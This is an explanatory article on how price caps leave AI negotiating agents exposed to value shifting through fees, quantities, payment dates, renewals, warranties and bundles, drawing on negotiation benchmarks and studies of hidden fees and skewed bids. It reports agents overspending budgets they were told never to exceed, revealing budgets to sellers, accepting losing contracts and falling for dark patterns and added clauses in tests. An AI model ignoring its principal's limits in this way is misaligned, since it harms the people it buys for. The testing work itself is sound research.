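# Checking the non-price terms of deals negotiated by AI agents

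## What does a price limit leave unchecked?

An AI negotiator is a software agent, built on a large language model, that exchanges offers and can accept a deal for a person or company, called the principal. The other side of the negotiation, human or AI, is called the counterpart. Companies and consumers are beginning to let such agents handle purchases, often with a price limit.

A price cap sets a maximum headline price, which is the quoted price of the item, usually per unit, before fees and other terms. A validator enforces the cap using ordinary code outside the language model. It receives a proposed deal and passes it, rejects it or escalates it to a person. The negotiator can write what it likes to the counterpart, but under a $50 cap a purchase at $51 a unit does not go through. Non-price terms are everything else in the deal that changes what it costs or is worth, including quantity,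 delivery, fees, payment dates, renewals, warranties and bundled items. A price cap does not stop a counterpart from shifting value, which means keeping the headline price attractive while changing the non-price terms to its own gain and the principal's loss.

The price cap is enforced in code because language models do not reliably obey a cap written in their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models negotiated to buy vehicles, electronics and real estate from other models, and were told not to go over budget "under any circumstances". The share of negotiations that ended in an over-budget purchase ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B.

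The agents overspent when their budgets were tight. Budgets in the experiment ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost, and no model overspent when it had the retail price or more to spend. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a summary of the experiment by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports a breach rate for Qwen2.5-7B of zero at the high budget, 18.7% at the middle one and 20.2% at the low one. The middle budget was halfway between wholesale and retail, so a deal within it was possible. One agent with $500 to spend on a smartphone paid $900.

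### Strict checks that cover only price

Newer models keep to their limits better. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which a model bargains as buyer or seller against a simulated counterpart. Thirteen models were tested on the same 1,800 episodes. Seven never committed what the benchmark counts as a critical violation, and the worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 2.06% of episodes. In a third of the episodes, no price was acceptable to both sides. The detailed breakdown covers ten of the models, and every violation in it occurred in these episodes. Nearly all of the violations were offers beyond the model's own limit that never became deals.

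The rules behind those figures are demanding. A model commits a critical violation in any of these cases:

- It proposes a price outside the public bounds for the episode.
- It offers or accepts a price worse than its own reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. A mere proposal counts, even if the counterpart turns it down.
- It takes an invalid action, such as accepting when no offer is on the table or making an offer without a price.

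The benchmark also logs lesser faults, among them a buyer bidding less than it bid before and a reply that code cannot parse.

However, the two sides negotiate only the price. Each turn consists of a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price, and a free-form message. The message may sway the counterpart, but only the decision and the price count towards compliance. Suppose a buyer offers $46 and adds in its message that it will pay a month in advance and accept a shorter warranty. Those promises don't affect its compliance record. This rule is fair in the simulator, where the buyer never has to keep them, but in a real purchase they could become part of the contract.

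The benchmark's commercial extension is a little closer to a real order because it includes quantity and costs. A merchant who buys *n* units at price *p*, resells them at *v*, pays *c* per unit to fulfil the sales and carries a fixed overhead *h* earns *n*(*v* − *p* − *c*) − *h*. But the scenario fixes quantity and costs in advance, so the model still bargains only over *p*. That is fine for a test of haggling, and Zhang and colleagues name richer multi-issue settings as a next step. But a clean compliance score is not evidence that a model can be trusted with a whole contract.

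Other recent work also defines the limit in terms of price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the seller model has a private cost limit, which the surrounding environment enforces from outside the model by intercepting any turn that breaks it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines individual rationality, the condition that an agent never agrees to something worse for it than no deal, as never accepting a price on the wrong side of the reservation price. This definition is correct when the deal covers a single item and price is the only term to settle. If the deal also includes a payment date, an agent can satisfy the definition and still leave its principal worse off than no deal would.

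Even the budget figures from Zhu and colleagues are based only on the headline price. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each round of dialogue and extracted the current offer, under instructions to ignore the price of insurance, warranties, gifts and accessories. In one example from its prompt, a seller asks $15,500 for a product and offers an extended warranty for another $1,200, and the correct extraction is $15,500. A buyer with a $16,000 budget who took both would spend $16,700 and still be counted as within budget. The published rates don't show whether this happened, or how often.

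A price cap also does little to get the buyer a good price below it. When Zhu and colleagues gave buyers a budget of 120% of the retail price, several models paid more than retail, often after disclosing their budget when the seller asked. On TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both complied perfectly but captured 53% and 69% of the available gain, respectively. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of a good deal, even when only price matters.

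### Two offers under one cap

Suppose a manufacturer needs 1,000 parts and caps the price at $50 each. Its AI negotiator brings back two offers with the same delivery date.

| Term | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline price per unit | $49.50 | $46.00 |
| Quantity | 1,000 | Minimum order of 1,200 |
| Fees | None | $2.80 handling fee per unit |
| Payment | 60 days after delivery | In full, 30 days before delivery |
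| Warranty | 24 months | 90 days |
| Renewal | None | Support plan, free for a year, then renews at $2,400 |

The validator passes both offers because $49.50 and $46.00 are under $50. Worse, a negotiator told to get the lowest possible price, as the buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* were, will prefer Offer B.

Several terms of Offer B work against the buyer. The minimum order adds 200 parts that nobody asked for, and the handling fee cancels out much of the discount. Payment is due 90 days earlier than under Offer A and before delivery, so the manufacturer pays before it can inspect any parts. The manufacturer is also responsible for a fault that appears in the fourth month, which the supplier would cover under Offer A. The renewal charge is due a year later, when whoever approved the purchase may have forgotten about the plan.

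Even so, Offer B is not necessarily the worse deal. A manufacturer that will use the extra 200 parts next quarter, has spare cash and finds faults within a week of installation might not mind its terms much. Which offer is better depends on what each term is worth to the particular buyer, and the validator doesn't have that information.

### How much the other terms can cost

A simple model shows how large the gap is. Write the buyer's gain from a deal, in money, as

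U = V − p + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here V is what the goods are worth to the buyer and p is the total price. Each x is a non-price term expressed as a number, such as days until payment or months of warranty, and each w is what one more unit of that term is worth to the buyer. w is negative when more is worse, as with days of delay. For a term with set options, such as a returns policy, each option has a money value that replaces w times x. If there is no deal, the gain is zero. AgenticPay, a simulated marketplace that Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Chats to Markets*, scores its buyers with this formula.

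A cap P on the total price guarantees that V − p is at least V − P, but if the other terms are left free, it guarantees nothing about the rest of the sum. If any term with a nonzero weight moves in the bad direction, each step lowers U by the size of the weight, while p stays the same. Because the term can move any distance, the buyer's loss has no bound. In practice, bankruptcy or a court would eventually limit the loss, independently of the cap.

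The picture changes once each term has a permitted range, from a lowest value a to a highest value b. If the buyer wants more of the term, the best permitted value is b and the worst is a, and the difference between them costs the buyer w(b − a). If the buyer wants less of it, the ends swap places and the cost is the same with the sign of w dropped. Because the terms simply add up, a counterpart can push all of them to their bad ends at once. The worst loss from the terms, measured from the best ones permitted, is therefore

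L = |w₁|(b₁ − a₁) + |w₂|(b₂ − a₂) + … + |wₙ|(bₙ − aₙ)

or, in words, the sum of weight times range. For a choice between options, the gap between the best and the worst option takes the place of weight times range.

Suppose that on another order each day of delay costs the buyer $200 and each month of warranty is worth $150. Delivery may take 5 to 15 days, and the warranty may run for 12 to 24 months. Compared with the best allowed terms, the worst would cost the buyer $200 × 10 plus $150 × 12, or $3,800. Lowering the price cap does not change that figure.

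A principal could rely on the price cap alone by setting it low enough to allow for the worst permitted terms. If the goods are worth $60,000 to the buyer on the best permitted terms, a cap of $56,200 on the total price ensures that no permitted deal is worse than buying nothing. But it also rejects an offer at $58,000 on the best terms, which would have left the buyer $2,000 better off. If the principal sets no ranges for the non-price terms, no cap is low enough to rule out a deal that is worse than buying nothing.

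The real exposure can be worse than the formula's result for two reasons. First, the p in the formula is the total price, whereas a price cap usually applies per unit. Total price is unit price times quantity, so a counterpart can respect a cap of $50 a unit and still raise the bill by raising the minimum order. A validator that never checks the quantity therefore cannot limit what the principal pays. Second, the formula adds up the terms as if they did not affect one another, but sometimes they do. For example, late delivery hurts more when the buyer has already paid in full, so the worst case can exceed the sum.

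### Why freezing the other terms is no solution

Fixing every non-price term in advance and letting the AI negotiator bargain only over price closes the gap left by a price limit, but it also removes much of the reason to negotiate.

The supplier has a gain of its own: the price, minus its cost C, plus its own weights s times the same terms. Add the two sides together and the price cancels, since every dollar the buyer pays is a dollar the supplier receives. What remains is

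V − C + (w₁ + s₁)x₁ + (w₂ + s₂)x₂ + … + (wₙ + sₙ)xₙ

Price divides the gain from trade and cannot increase it. A non-price term can, whenever the two sides' weights on it do not cancel.

Some terms work just like price. A handling fee costs the buyer a dollar for every dollar the supplier collects, so the weights are −1 and +1 and the fee creates no joint gain. A principal can therefore refuse all such fees and insist on one inclusive price without giving up any joint gain. Changing a payment date, however, can make both sides better off. Suppose a supplier is short of cash and would gain $1,500 from being paid a month sooner, while the buyer, who has money in the bank, would lose $400. Paying sooner creates a joint gain of $1,100. If the supplier also takes $900 off the price, the buyer ends up $500 ahead and the supplier $600 ahead, and a rule that fixed the payment date would have prevented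 both gains.

If the supplier takes only $100 off, the buyer loses $300 and the supplier gains $1,400. The date moves by the same month as in the earlier deal and the headline price still falls, so a price cap passes both deals. Neither the price nor the change of date is enough alone to show that the earlier deal is a sensible trade and this one is value shifting.

Permitted ranges reduce the dilemma but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues point out that the joint gain is linear in each numerical term, so it is highest at one end of the range. Narrowing a range to protect the buyer can therefore exclude the deal that would have been best for both sides. Ideally a principal would set tight ranges on terms that only transfer money and loose ranges on terms the two sides value differently, but that requires knowing the counterpart's weights, which are private. A buyer can still use its own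 weights to judge a particular trade. If it knows that paying a month earlier costs it $400, it can accept the $900 discount and refuse the $100 one, as long as its validator receives the payment date along with the price.

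## How can a counterpart move value into other terms?

A counterpart moves value by pairing a price cut with a change to some other term. If the cut lowers the total price by d, and the other change is worth g to the counterpart and costs the buyer c, then the counterpart gains g − d and the buyer gains d − c. The counterpart has shifted value when d is smaller than both g and c, because it gains while the buyer loses. In an honest trade, d is smaller than g but larger than c, so both sides gain.

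Suppose a supplier takes $300 off an order and shortens the warranty from 24 months to 12. The shorter warranty saves the supplier $500 in expected repairs but costs the buyer $800, because a breakdown in the second year would also stop the buyer's production line. After the discount, the supplier gains $200 and the buyer loses $500. If the supplier instead gives the discount in return for delivering two weeks later, in its quiet season, it also saves $500, but the buyer has enough stock to wait and loses only $100, so each side gains $200.

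The shorter warranty leaves the two sides $300 worse off in total, but a supplier can also gain value without causing a combined loss. For example, adding a $400 fee alongside a $300 discount moves $100 to the supplier and leaves the combined value unchanged, because a fee only transfers money.

Buyers agree to such deals when they underestimate c. If a buyer believes the change costs it b, it accepts any discount larger than b. The shift therefore works whenever d is larger than b but smaller than both g and c. A buyer that looks only at price behaves as if b were zero, so a discount of one dollar is enough. The counterpart can do this without lying if it finds a term that the buyer undervalues.

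The discount may also be fictitious. The discount d should be measured from the price the counterpart would otherwise have accepted, which may be well below its opening price. A supplier that would have sold at $5,000 can open at $5,500 and then offer $500 off in exchange for a shorter warranty, in which case d is zero. The buyer cannot observe what price the supplier would have accepted, though quotes from other suppliers give some idea of it.

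### The terms one by one

The simplest way for a supplier to exploit quantity is to sell the buyer more than it wants. In the earlier Offer B, the minimum order of 1,200 parts costs $55,200 before fees. If the manufacturer has no use for the extra 200, it pays $55.20 for each part it needs. A supplier can also deliver less for the same money. If a pack of 12 at $60 becomes a pack of 10 at $57, the price per pack falls by 5%, but the price per piece rises from $5.00 to $5.70. Units can also be ambiguous. A metric ton is 1,000 kilograms and a US short ton is about 907, so a buyer that expects metric tons but gets short tons at the same price "per ton" pays 10% more per kilogram. A check that multiplies price by quantity catches the oversized order but misses the smaller pack and the smaller ton unless it also receives the size of the unit.

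Delivery terms determine when the goods arrive, who pays the freight and who bears the loss if they are damaged in transit. A supplier that promises "dispatch within ten days" has not committed to an arrival date, and an "estimated" date leaves it free to serve better-paying customers first. Under an "ex works" price, the buyer pays for carriage and bears the risk from the supplier's premises onward, whereas under a delivered price the supplier does both. If a supplier switches from delivered to ex works and cuts the price by $1,000, but freight and insurance cost $1,800, the buyer is $800 worse off. The offer still passes the price cap and a check that the contract contains a delivery date.

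A supplier can use fees to split one price into a base price and compulsory extras for handling, processing or packaging. It may reveal the extras only at checkout or on the invoice. It may also charge for access to the low price. For example, a $120 annual membership that saves $5 an order breaks even only at the 24th order. A cap on the quoted price does not cover any of these fees, and even a cap on the agreed total does not cover a fee that first appears on the invoice.

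A counterpart can also gain value by changing the payment schedule. The total stays the same, so a validator that only adds up the payments won't detect the change. Paying for a $50,000 order 90 days sooner costs a buyer that borrows at 12% a year about $1,480, and it may save the supplier from having to borrow. A deposit has the same effect on the part of the price it covers. On a longer project, a contractor can front-load the milestone payments, collecting 60% at signing and 30% when the buyer approves the plans, which leaves 10% for the work itself. The buyer then stands to lose more if the contractor fails, and the contractor has less reason to finish.

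Renewal clauses can place costs in later years, where a check on this year's budget won't catch them. For example, a service that costs $10,000 in the first year and renews automatically with an 8% annual price increase will cost $10,800 in the second year and $11,664 in the third. The contract may let the buyer leave only if it gives notice between 90 and 60 days before the year ends, and a buyer that misses this window by even a day must pay for another year. The supplier then earns money from customers who would have left if it had asked them whether to renew.

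A warranty's length is easy to check, so a supplier that wants to save on repairs may prefer to keep the length and weaken other terms. A warranty that passes a check for 24 months of cover can still exclude the parts that wear out, which are the most likely to fail. It can also cap the remedy at the price of the faulty part, so a buyer who loses $5,000 of production to a broken $46 component gets $46 back.

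Bundles let a supplier take its margin on an item that has no price cap. It can sell a printer for $200, under a $250 cap, only if the buyer also signs a $600 toner contract. It can add slow-moving stock to the order to clear it. It can also add a free trial that becomes a paid subscription after 30 days unless someone cancels. The trial's price of zero passes any cap, and a check that the order contains everything the buyer asked for won't detect the addition.

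### Fees that appear at checkout

The best evidence on how people respond to fees revealed late in a purchase comes from StubHub, a site where people resell event tickets. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that the site ran on several million visitors in August 2015. StubHub showed a random half of its US visitors the full price of every ticket from the start. The other half saw only the sellers' list prices until checkout, where the site added a fee of about 15% and any shipping charge. Sellers could not set different prices for the two groups.

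Visitors who saw the fee late spent 20.6% more during the experiment. They were 14.1% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, choosing more expensive and generally better seats. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to this shift to more expensive tickets. A buyer who overlooks a percentage fee may therefore also choose the wrong product, because expensive tickets look like better value than they are.

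Many people reacted when the fee appeared. On the last page before purchase, 18.5% of the late-fee group bought tickets, against 33.4% of those who had seen full prices all along. But the late-fee group had selected tickets more often, and that outweighed the losses at checkout. Fewer than a quarter went back from checkout to look for something cheaper. The practice worked even though StubHub showed buyers the correct total before they paid.

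Experience helped only a little. Among visitors with at least ten earlier visits, late fees raised spending by 15%, compared with about 22% among new visitors. These groups differ in other ways too, so the gap may not be due to learning.

The effect is not universal. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema chain. When the chain hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout, more customers began a purchase but more abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out. One plausible reason is that someone who has already picked a film has little left to compare, whereas a StubHub visitor is choosing among many seats. Software can repeat a comparison very easily, but only tests can show whether AI negotiators do so.

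### Why rivals do not expose hidden charges

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competitors may not stop this by advertising honest prices. The paper defines a shrouded attribute as a product feature that the firm hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. It cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over its life.

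Gabaix and Laibson's main example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. If no guest thinks about the extras when booking, competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. Suppose a rival offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the other hotel's charges. A guest who hears the warning can still take the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a cell phone or taking a taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. The total is $90, so the guest stays with the hotel that hid the charges. Educating customers makes them less profitable without winning them over, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

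The result depends on how many guests overlook the extras. Let m be the share who do, f the most the hotel can charge for extras, and e the cost of avoiding them. Competition lowers the room price by m × f, because the hotel earns that much per guest from the extras. An informed guest who avoids them therefore pays 100 − mf + e in all, which beats the honest rival's $100 when

m > e/f

With e at $10 and f at $20, the threshold is one half. If 60% of guests overlook the extras, the room costs $88 and an informed guest pays $98 in total, so the honest hotel attracts nobody. If 40% overlook them, the room costs $92 and an informed guest pays $102, so the honest hotel can win. Hidden charges persist when many buyers miss them and the others can avoid them cheaply.

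In the same example, when 60% of guests overlook the extras, each of them pays $108 for a stay that costs $100 to supply. The extra $8 subsidises the guests who notice the extras. Competition keeps the hotel from making excess profit, but it doesn't protect guests who look only at the room price. A principal whose validator checks only the headline price is in the same position as those guests.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, firms still hide a charge that nobody can avoid, like StubHub's fee, as long as some buyers are unaware of it. But strong competition lowers the base price by the full amount of the charge, so buyers pay no more overall. A buyer negotiating with only one supplier can be less sure of that reduction, because no rival is pushing the base price down.

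### How a skewed bid wins and then costs more

A supplier can also shift value among the lines of a single contract, even when the buyer checks the total. In many public works contracts, the buyer lists the items it needs with an estimated quantity for each, and every bidder names a price per unit. The buyer chooses the bid with the lowest total at the estimated quantities, but later pays the winner's unit prices on the quantities the job actually uses. A bidder can therefore skew its bid by charging more for items it expects to exceed their estimates and less for items it expects to fall short.

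The figures below adapt an example from Bolotnyy and Vasserman's *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (2019).

| | Estimated quantity | Actual quantity | Balanced bid, per unit | Skewed bid, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (tons) | 10 | 12 | $14 | $46 |
| Traffic cones (packs) | 20 | 16 | $18 | $1 |
| Total on estimated quantities | | | $500 | $480 |
| Payment on actual quantities | | | $456 | $568 |

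The skewed bidder has inspected the site and expects the job to take 12 tons of concrete and 16 packs of cones. Each dollar it adds to the unit price of concrete raises its bid by $10 but its revenue by $12. Each dollar it takes off the unit price of cones lowers its bid by $20 but its revenue by only $16. It therefore moves nearly all of its price onto the concrete and uses part of the gain to undercut its rival. The buyer compares the skewed bid of $480 with the rival's $500, chooses the skewed bid and ends up paying $568. It would have paid the rival $456. The skewed bid passes both a $500 cap on the total and a $50 cap on every unit price.

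The weak point is scoring bids with fixed estimates. *Optimal Scaling Auctions* (Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, 2024) shows that when a weight in such a scoring rule changes, bidders substitute between items much as shoppers do when a price changes. A supplier with better information can likewise exploit any validator that scores an offer with guessed quantities.

Risk limits how far bidders skew their prices. If concrete costs the bidder $12 a ton and cones $18 a pack, the skewed bid earns $136 when the job takes 12 tons. If the job takes only 8 tons, the skewed bid earns nothing, while the balanced bid still earns $16. In data on 440 bridge projects in Massachusetts, Bolotnyy and Vasserman found that contractors bid high on items that later ran over, but bid lower on items whose quantities were hard to predict. Most unit prices were well above zero.

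Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation*, studied 312 road construction contracts in Vermont, most of which the state amended after awarding them. They estimate that strategically skewed bids raised contractors' margins by 3–4% on whole projects and by 7–9% on the items whose quantities the state later increased. Contractors kept their total bids competitive by lowering their markups on the other items.

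In US Forest Service timber auctions the roles are reversed, because the bidders are buying. *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) describes a tract that the Forest Service estimates to be half Douglas fir and half western hemlock. Suppose a bidder believes the tract is 60% fir and bids $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. Its average bid is $100 on the official estimate, but it expects to pay only $90. Across 697 auctions in Oregon and Washington, winners had skewed their bids in the profitable direction 58% of the time, and the skew was larger when the official estimate was further off.

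On average the winners paid $36,486 less than they had bid, or about 9%. Of that, $27,151 was unrelated to skewing and came from tracts that yielded less timber than the Forest Service had estimated. The other $9,335 came from the mix of species, which is where skewing is profitable.

Buyers have found skewing hard to forbid. Massachusetts reserves the right to reject heavily skewed bids but has never successfully enforced it, even though most bids are skewed enough to qualify for rejection. In 2017 the state tried to set a minimum price for each item but gave up after bidders protested. A fixed total price would remove the incentive to skew, since the contractor would receive the same amount whatever quantities the job used. But the contractor would bear the whole risk of a bad estimate and charge for it. Bolotnyy and Vasserman's 2019 draft estimates that fixed totals would raise the state's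 spending by 85% on the median project, while paying on an even blend of estimated and actual quantities would raise it by 3.6%.

Better estimates look more promising. A more predictable process could lower the price of a typical auction by 14.5%, according to an account of the same research by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023). Most of this evidence comes from contractors and ticket buyers, and it covers fees and quantities. It does not show how often suppliers exploit delivery dates, payment schedules, renewals, warranties or bundles. For those terms, the only support is that suppliers have an incentive to exploit them.

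### When competition and reputation limit the damage

Competition protected the Forest Service quite well. When its estimate of the species mix was off by five percentage points, the gap between the winning bid and the payment widened by about $4 per thousand board feet of timber. But winning bids also rose by about $3.22, so the Forest Service lost only $0.76, which Athey and Levin could not distinguish from zero. Its auctions drew six bidders on average, and firms rarely bid without inspecting the tract, so several could spot the same error, and each had to give up most of the expected profit to win. Vermont's road contracts drew about three bidders each, which may partly explain why skewing was more profitable there, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

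Competition of this kind works because the rivals know about the opportunity and pass the gain back to the buyer through a lower total price. It fails when only one supplier has the information. It also fails when the buyer ranks offers by headline price, because rivals then cut that price and recover the money through other terms, as in the hotel example. An AI negotiator that collects ten quotes and compares only the price per unit, rather than all the terms, may choose the supplier with the worst fees.

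Reputation limits value shifting when the buyer notices the loss, blames the supplier and takes its business elsewhere. Showing the fee late did not drive StubHub's customers away. Among people who bought during the experiment, those who saw the fee late were 3.3% less likely to stop buying over the following year than those who saw full prices. Blake and colleagues also found no significant difference in return rates among users who had logged in before the experiment, whom StubHub could track whether or not they bought. When the experiment ended, StubHub showed the fee late to all its customers.

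Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account, which suggests they learn to avoid them. But new customers keep arriving, and banks keep inventing charges that nobody has learned to avoid yet.

Public buyers often make little use of what they learn. In Massachusetts, a contractor's right to bid generally does not depend on its past performance. The state asks its engineers to score each contractor at the end of a project, but they often don't, and Bolotnyy and Vasserman found no score low enough to affect a firm's eligibility.

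Reputation should deter a supplier most from worsening terms whose effects show up quickly, such as a delivery date, because the buyer knows within days that the goods are late. It should deter least for a capped warranty remedy, which most buyers never test, and for an escalator clause that raises the price three years later. It does little to deter a supplier that sells mainly to first-time buyers, whichever term is involved.

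## Do AI negotiators notice when other terms turn against them?

To resist a bad term, an AI negotiator has to notice it, work out what it costs, and refuse the deal or ask for a better one. In the earlier example, a supplier took $300 off an order but shortened the warranty by a year, which cost the buyer $800. A negotiator might accept that deal because it read only the price, because it saw the shorter warranty but guessed that it would cost $100, or because it calculated the $800 correctly but had instructions that stressed closing deals. The purchase is the same in each case, but the remedy is different. A negotiator that overlooks terms needs a complete list of them, one that misjudges costs needs a calculation, and one that accepts known losses needs a validator that blocks the deal.

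In experiments, recent models rarely accept a loss when they have the formula for their own profit, and they refuse outrageous clauses. They are worse at trading one term against another and at avoiding suppliers whose problems only become apparent when the goods arrive.

### Items slipped into a cart

A simple way to test whether an agent notices unwanted terms is to add an item that nobody asked for. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrickyArena, a set of four mock websites: a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal. The sites contain 14 dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users into decisions they did not mean to make. In one task, an agent has to buy the best-reviewed water bottle, and the shop also adds a warranty to the cart. The agent fails if it checks out without removing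 the warranty.

Such designs are common. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks abroad, in which nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined had at least one possible dark pattern.

The experiment tested six web agents (programs that operate a browser for a user) running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a site had a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. This average includes designs that cost the user no money, such as cookie pop-ups, so it doesn't measure how often the agents bought unwanted warranties. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure describes older agents and may not hold for current ones.

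The agents that were best at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable to deceptive designs, perhaps because an agent that never reaches the checkout cannot buy anything by mistake. Most agents fell for more of these designs when they could see screenshots as well as the page's code. Some designs that had no effect alone worked in combination.

Even the most effective warnings, which gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular design, reduced the agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average. These agents had been told about the design, so ignorance of it cannot explain all the failures. But the experiment judged agents by a log of their clicks and keystrokes, which doesn't reveal whether an agent that paid for the warranty overlooked the extra line in the cart or saw it and left it there. A validator that compared the cart with the user's request would catch the warranty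 in either case.

### Working out what a deal is worth

An experiment can largely remove the problem of noticing by putting every term in front of both sides. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which bargained over a quantity and a total payment in 9,840 negotiations. The seller makes each unit for $30. The buyer resells it for $60 and gets nothing for unsold units. Only the buyer knows whether it can expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. If demand is D, the quantity is q and the payment is T, the expected profits are

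Buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

Seller: T − 30q

where E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. The prompts gave these formulas to both sides and told them to reject any contract that would lose them money.

A deal at a good price can still be a bad deal if the buyer orders too much. Suppose a buyer has a price cap of $50 a unit and agrees to pay $45. Demand averages 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. If the buyer orders 40 units, it sells about 36 of them on average and makes about $360. If it orders 60, it sells about 40 and loses about $305, even though the price is still under the cap.

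In 2,160 of the negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself under the main set of conditions. The table shows how often one side accepted a contract with a negative expected profit.

| Models | Money-losing contracts |
|---|---|
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% |
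| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% |

Of the nine models, only the last two do not reason step by step before answering. They are also among the oldest, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning or general progress explains the difference.

GPT-4o-mini's poor result here contrasts with its result in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where it was the model least likely to go over budget. The tasks differ in many ways, but a model that keeps to a price limit can evidently be very bad at judging a deal with two terms.

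Buyers made most of the mistakes. In 109 of the 138 money-losing contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, and in the other 29 the seller accepted less than its costs. Liang and Xu suggest that the seller has the easier calculation, because it multiplies the quantity by $30, while the buyer has to estimate sales from uncertain demand. Many non-price terms also require estimating something uncertain. The value of a warranty, for example, depends on how likely the product is to break.

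In 1,440 negotiations between flagship models and other companies' models, only three contracts lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Qwen3-Max also got poor terms in profitable deals. As a seller, it kept only 21% of the joint gain against Gemini-3-Pro and 34% against GPT-5.2. A validator that only blocks losses would pass nearly all of those deals.

These loss rates include both failures to value a contract correctly and failures to refuse a losing one. Liang and Xu point out that a model may have miscalculated its profit, skipped the check or ignored the instruction. The rates are probably also lower than in an ordinary purchase, where the buyer isn't given a correct formula for its profit.

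### Gains that neither side claims

A negotiator can avoid losses and still miss most of the good trades between terms. AgenticPay, the simulated marketplace that Liu and colleagues built, tests this with more terms and more private information. For example, a landlord and a tenant might negotiate the rent, the length of the lease and who pays for utilities. Each negotiator's prompt lists what every term is worth to its own side, using the weights from the earlier utility formula, but not what the terms are worth to the other side. Every proposal must specify every term.

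Liu and colleagues ran five models on 160 tasks, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. The agents nearly always reached an agreement. The share of tasks that ran out of time ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 8.2% for InternVL3-38B. But the agreements achieved only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain.

By comparison, the models in Liang and Xu's experiment captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain, before accounting for delay. They had only two terms to settle, and both sides knew the seller's cost. In AgenticPay, a negotiator has to discover what the other side cares about before it can propose a useful swap. A buyer might have to ask what discount the supplier would give for earlier payment. The agents usually settled within seven rounds, so the 20-round limit was rarely the obstacle.

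Unclaimed gain does not measure exploitation, because fees and other pure transfers leave the joint gain unchanged. The division of that gain was often lopsided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the largest possible joint gain in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements did so with a reasonably even split.

Some agreements also appear to have been worse than no deal for one side. InternVL3-38B captured an average of 57% of the possible joint gain across its agreements, but 29% on another of the benchmark's measures, which counts failed negotiations and these harmful agreements as zero. Timeouts are too rare to explain the difference, so harmful agreements probably account for most of it. The negotiators could see how much weight each term carried for them, so they seem to have failed either to value the terms or to refuse them.

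### An outrageous clause at a perfect price

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI sellers would accept bad terms written in prose. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition to its message, such as a right to refunds for a century or lifelong lease renewals at a fixed rent. The condition was not in the structured contract, so a check of the contract's fields would have missed it. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct consistently noticed and refused these conditions.

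Encouragingly, both models read the text around an offer and turned down a perfect headline price because of it. But a century of refunds is unacceptable at almost any price, so the seller did not have to calculate anything. A seller that rejected every added clause would also have passed, although it would lose good business in practice.

A moderate clause is harder to judge, because an AI negotiator could understand it perfectly and still be wrong about whether to accept the deal. Suppose a tenant offers the full $2,000 a month to a landlord who would have taken $1,950, and asks for the right to renew for a second year at the same rent. The landlord expects to be able to charge $2,080 by then. The higher rent brings in an extra $600 in the first year, but the renewal right costs the landlord $960 in the second year if the tenant uses it. Leaving aside the cost of finding a new tenant, the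 offer is worth taking only if the chance of renewal is below 62.5%.

Real counterparts can also adapt. After a refusal, a buyer might shorten the clause from a hundred years to five, or move it into a long document of standard terms. Liu and colleagues describe their test as small and leave milder clauses and adaptive attackers to future work.

### A year of buying from dishonest suppliers

The broadest test of bad terms is *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run simulated online shops for a year. Each model played the year five times. It could buy stock from 576 suppliers, of which 152 (26%) were fraudulent. The instructions warned that some suppliers were dishonest but did not identify them.

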